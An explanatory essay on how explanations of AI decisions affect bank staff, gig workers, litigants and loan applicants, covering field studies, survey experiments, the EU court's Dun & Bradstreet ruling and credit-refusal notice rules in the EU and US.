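Carter and Hersh ran a randomised experiment inside a large bank that measured staff opinions rather than decisions. They built a dashboard that predicted whether a loan's final payout would be late, and surveyed 685 analysts, managers and other staff before and after they used it. A randomly chosen group also saw explanations, including charts of the Shapley values for each prediction.

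*Will AI Accelerate the Intra-Firm Digital Divide* (Carter and Hersh, 2022) reports that explanations raised trust in the predictions by 4.5% overall. Senior staff and self-described AI novices trusted the predictions less than others did without explanations, but were five to seven times as likely to trust them when shown explanations. This could still be a small change. For example, if 2% of novices trusted the predictions without explanations, 10% to 14% would trust them with explanations.

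The December version, *Explainable AI Helps Bridge the AI Skills Gap* (Carter and Hersh, 2022), is more cautious and reports only "some evidence" that the reluctant groups responded more strongly. It also reports that staff who were shown explanations found the predictions more useful but felt they understood them less.

The fall in perceived understanding is surprising, since the charts were meant to make the predictions clearer. A chart of Shapley values may show users how complicated the model is, and so reduce the kind of overconfidence that Chromik and colleagues found. If so, the lower ratings may have been more accurate. It is equally possible that the staff in Carter and Hersh's study found the charts confusing.

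The group with explanations also saw measures of the model's performance. People who learn that a model is usually right have a reason to find it useful, whatever the Shapley chart shows, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the performance measures. The results also cover only trust and perceived usefulness, not whether anyone handled late loans better.

### What staff tell customers

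In all these studies, the person who sees the explanation is also the person who decides. In some organisations, the AI decides and an employee has to justify the result to someone else. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *'Let Me Explain'*, studied this at a large German bank, a company that develops new plant varieties, and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. They observed staff at work and interviewed them and the people they served, over periods of two to six years.

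In 2017, a bank began using an AI tool to make its loan decisions. Loan consultants enter the customer's data, and the tool approves or refuses the loan. If it refuses, it also produces a page of bullet points that approximate the reasons. Consultants can't easily overrule the decision, but they still have to explain it to the customer.

Consultants often found the reasons baffling. One described a refusal for a customer with an above-average income and no debts, where the only reason shown was "unstable financial situation". Consultants also worried that customers would see no point in visiting them if a computer made the decisions. So they kept the screen turned away and gave their own reasons, based on what had commonly led to refusals before. One said it was convenient to blame inflation for a new income threshold, since the customer had no way of knowing.

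In one meeting the researchers observed, a consultant told a customer that the problem was his credit history. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about, and the customer let the matter drop.

A customer in this position learns nothing reliable about the decision. Even if the tool's page was faithful to the model, the employee may have given him an unrelated reason, and he may spend months trying to correct a credit record that was never the problem. The faithfulness tests described earlier would not detect this, because they compare the model with what the software displays and don't check what an employee says afterwards.

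The consultants had little chance to find out that their explanations were failing. Most customers apply for a loan only once or a few times over several years, and those who doubted the explanation tended to defer to the consultant or try another bank.

Seed sorters at the plant company had more opportunity to learn, because they worked continually with the supply chain managers to whom they had to justify the AI's choice of seeds. At first they also hid the AI's output and gave vague answers about the colour of the seeds. The managers kept asking questions, and the sorters gradually began to use the AI's charts in these conversations.

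Unlike the loan consultants, the recruiters put the AI's graphs and personality scores at the centre of their explanations from the start. They did this because they had to present the AI's chosen candidates to senior managers, who thought they could judge candidates just as well themselves. Mayer and colleagues conclude that what staff do with an explanation depends on whether the listener respects their expertise and whether they meet often enough to learn what the listener needs.

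Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), based on a multi-year field study in the same three industries, reports that employees rarely pass on AI outputs unchanged. Observation and interviews are well suited to discovering this behaviour, since the bank's software doesn't record when a consultant invents a reason, but they are less suited to measuring how common it is. The researchers observed the bank, which has about 135,000 employees, for about 31 days, and consultants may have behaved better than usual while being observed.

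## Survey experiments and court rulings on people affected by decisions

The bank customer whose consultant insisted on a credit entry he didn't know about had no prediction to accept or overrule. People in his position need to know whether the decision was a mistake, whether to contest it, and what to change before they apply again. Recent survey experiments have mostly measured how willing they are to accept a decision, while courts and legislators have been working out what organisations must tell those affected.

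### Delivery riders and patients

Yang, Lu and Cooke (2025), in *Demystifying AI for the workforce*, tested how 1,107 gig workers would respond to decisions by the software that manages them. The workers delivered food for a large Chinese platform, according to *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, a piece the researchers wrote for the Journal of Management Studies. On such platforms, software assigns orders and rates the riders, who often have no human manager to ask.

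Each explanation was either factual (what led to the decision) or counterfactual, and either local (about the worker's own case) or global. Workers accepted decisions more readily when explanations were counterfactual rather than factual, and when they were local rather than global. Combining local and counterfactual explanations reduced these benefits, which Yang and colleagues attribute to mental overload. A follow-up study with a simpler scenario had the same results.

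The paper's abstract doesn't make clear how bad the combination was. Suppose workers rate their acceptance at 3.0 with a global, factual explanation and 3.5 with one that is either local or counterfactual. If the benefits added up, an explanation that was both would score 4.0. The abstract is consistent with a score of 3.7, which would fall short of that but still be the highest, and with a score of 3.2, which would be worse than either improvement alone. Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that acceptance drops when workers get both improvements at once.

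The sample messages in the journal's article don't settle this, because they differ in more than the number of explanations. In the overloaded message, Alex, a rider rushing through traffic, reads about a 15% rise in "latency in the downtown zone" and a deviation from "the optimal algorithm". In the recommended message, Alex reads only that accepting the next two orders within 30 seconds would help. The overloaded message is full of jargon and gives no advice, so its faults may have little to do with combining two kinds of explanation.

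Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of whether an explanation helps the rider. Suppose a fault in the app recorded three of Alex's deliveries as late. Advice to accept orders faster would give Alex something to do but no reason to check the delivery record, whereas a list of the three deliveries marked late would expose the mistake. The overload finding concerns explanations that arrive together, so a platform could send the advice during the shift and the list afterwards.

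Alex would then have to reach someone who can correct the record. In Information Age's *AI bosses causing headaches for gig workers*, Alexi Edwards, a gig worker and union delegate, describes having to get past a "hostile AI gatekeeper" to reach human support staff. An EU directive on platform work requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems and to provide human review of significant decisions. Finland must put the directive into national law by December 2026, according to LAB University of Applied Sciences' *Beyond the Black Box*, but the article argues that knowing how an algorithm works doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Human review would probably help a rider with a wrong record more than the information would.

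Patients and doctors may want different explanations from the same system. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study that used clinical scenarios with physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals likewise seem to suit loan applicants better than loan officers. But the proxies' satisfaction doesn't show that they understood the diagnosis, and a counterfactual often gives a patient less to act on than it gives a borrower, since a patient can't do much with the information that a clear scan would have ruled out pneumonia.

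### Trust in an unfavourable ruling

Researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results.

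On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the process explanation and to 4.33 with the outcome explanation.

The process explanation lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points and the outcome explanation by 0.93, so most of the effect occurred without any explanation of the ruling itself. This could be reasonable, since people who learn that a system is reliable have less reason to appeal. But feeling respected was the strongest driver of trust, statistically accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can treat people with respect and still decide their cases wrongly.

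Whether fewer appeals are a good result depends on which rulings people stop appealing. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and an appeal always corrects a wrong one. Without explanations, half of the losing parties appeal.

| What the losing party receives | Appeals against right rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | Wrong rulings that stand |
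|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| An explanation that makes everyone less likely to appeal | 360 | 40 | 60 |
| An explanation that helps people spot mistakes | 320 | 80 | 20 |

Both explanations reduce appeals from 500 to 400, but the reassuring one leaves 10 more people with a wrong ruling, while the informative one leaves 30 fewer. Either would spare many people a hopeless appeal, and researchers can't distinguish the two by measuring participants' average intention to appeal. They could do so by giving some participants a mistaken ruling and others a correct one, just as experiments on reliance compare right and wrong predictions.

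Courts don't seem to be collecting this kind of evidence either. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports on a review of AI in the justice system which found that performance measures cover efficiency but not whether AI helps people deal with their legal problems. A drop of 100 appeals would therefore count as the same efficiency saving whether or not AI had helped the people involved.

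*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two values of contesting a decision: correcting errors and respecting the litigant's dignity. If dignity matters in itself, even an unsuccessful appeal can have value because the litigant has had a hearing. The paper also discusses whether an explanation must be faithful to the AI or can be a plausible approximation. An approximation might be enough to make people feel respected, but it is a poor basis for correcting errors because it may omit the step where the AI went wrong.

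### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case on what companies must explain began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, which had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. CK asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that people subject to such decisions can request under the GDPR.

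According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025), the company then gave CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. If, for example, the company had scored her age, address and sex out of 100 and taken the average, each would have counted for a third, but CK still couldn't have told whether her address had earned 90 points or 10. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the score was good, which made the refusal even more puzzling.

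In 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. The company provided nothing further, yet Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the decision, ruled that it had done enough. CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert, who listed the minimum she should receive:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
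- the value the company gave her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data get the same value.

She could have used the ranges to learn things that an attribution can't show, such as whether moving to another district would change her score. The expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check its answers.

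The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice answered that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the Court suggests but does not require.

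The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A language model could write a sensible paragraph about why companies turn down customers like CK, but the paragraph wouldn't meet this requirement unless it described how this company had assessed her.

The Court also ruled that handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) explains that describing every step of the calculation fails for the same reason. If the company used a model with 1,000 decision trees, the algorithm would fill a book with branching diagrams. A record of every step might list 10,000 comparisons, such as whether CK was under 30. She could confirm that each one was correct and still not know what had counted against her.

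An explanation that is easy to understand can be hard to check. CK could understand a short summary, but she would have to trust the company that it was accurate. With the formula and the values, she or an adviser could recalculate the score, but companies often regard their formulas as trade secrets.

The Court held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A regulator could therefore examine a formula that the customer never sees and tell her whether the company's summary is accurate.

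### Reasons for refusing credit

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but it can still apply when a bank officer signs off on the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The right probably applies if the officer nearly always follows the model's 45%, but it may not if the officer treats that figure as a minor part of the evidence.

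Two newer EU laws go further. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any credit check that involves automated processing of personal data. According to SmarterArticles, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and have a person review the assessment and the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring and judging creditworthiness. The affected person can obtain an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

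Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so such a delay could cause disputes over when an applicant can first rely on Article 86.

The US duty is narrower, but it applies however the lender reached its decision, with or without AI. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. So a US bank couldn't give only the reason CK's phone operator gave, an insufficient credit rating.

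| Rule | When it applies | What the applicant can get | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | A lender refuses credit, with or without AI | The specific main reasons | In force; the July 2026 changes didn't affect refusal letters |
| GDPR, Article 15 | A decision is solely automated, or a lender draws strongly on an automated score | Which of her data the company used, and how | In force; Court ruling in February 2025 |
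| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit check involves automated processing | An explanation and a human review | From 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision is based on a high-risk system's output | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the original timetable |
| Colorado's AI law | A bank uses AI to refuse a loan | The data the AI used, and a way to correct it | From 1 January 2027 |

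### A notice for the refused loan applicant

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant with $4,000 in her account: "We have refused your application. The main reasons were your account balance and your age." If those were the main factors, the letter probably satisfies the US rule. It doesn't meet the Court of Justice's requirements, because it names the data without explaining how the bank used them. It is also nearly useless to her, because she still doesn't know what balance the bank has on file, how much more she would need, or whether the model scores older or younger borrowers higher.

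The bank could easily add a few lines, since it already has the data and can rerun the model with different inputs. Suppose it changes her age to 40 and the predicted risk falls from 45% to 39%, just below the 40% limit.

| Line in the notice | Required in the US? | Use under the Court's test | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main reasons were your balance and your age. | Yes | Names the main data | Ask about those two factors |
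| We used a balance of $4,000, an age of 32 and an income of $50,000. | No | Shows which data the bank used | Spot a wrong figure |
| Our model put your risk of default at 45%, and our limit is 40%. | No | Describes the procedure | See how close she came |
| With $14,000 in your account and nothing else changed, we would have approved the loan. | No | Shows how the bank used her balance | Save, or borrow elsewhere |
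| At age 40, with nothing else changed, your risk would have been 39%. | No | Shows how the bank used her age | Challenge the use of age |
| You can send us corrections or new evidence and ask for a person to review the decision. | No | Separate right under the GDPR if the decision was solely automated | Contest the decision |

The line about age is useless as advice because she can't change her age, but it shows that age alone made the difference between approval and refusal. US law restricts how lenders may use age, so a bank that showed applicants only changes they could make would hide the information most likely to support a discrimination complaint.

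The line about savings needs a time limit, because it is true only for the model and her details on the day of the decision. The bank could promise to honour the figure for six months if her other details stay the same. Without that promise, she might spend two years saving $10,000 and then find that the bank has replaced the model.

Suppose the bank has recorded her balance wrongly and she actually had $14,000. The short letter might lead her to think that this wasn't enough, whereas the line with her data in the longer notice would let her see the error in seconds.

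The harder case is an applicant who was refused a loan she would have repaid, even though all her data are correct. As Freiesleben and colleagues argue, no explanation of the model can show her that she would have repaid it. She needs outside evidence, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, and a reviewer with the authority to change the result. A reviewer who sees only the same 45% and the same attribution will probably reach the same decision.

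Six lines are probably less likely to cause the overload that Yang and colleagues describe, because the applicant can read her letter at home, while a delivery rider may be in traffic. The bank could still put the corrections and the review first, since those have deadlines, and the advice on saving last.

To test whether the longer notice works, the bank could send each version to a random half of refused applicants, then audit a sample of files from each half for errors in the data. The better notice would lead more applicants with wrong data, and fewer with correct data, to contest the refusal. The bank shouldn't just count complaints, and a court shouldn't just count appeals, because the total doesn't show how many were justified.
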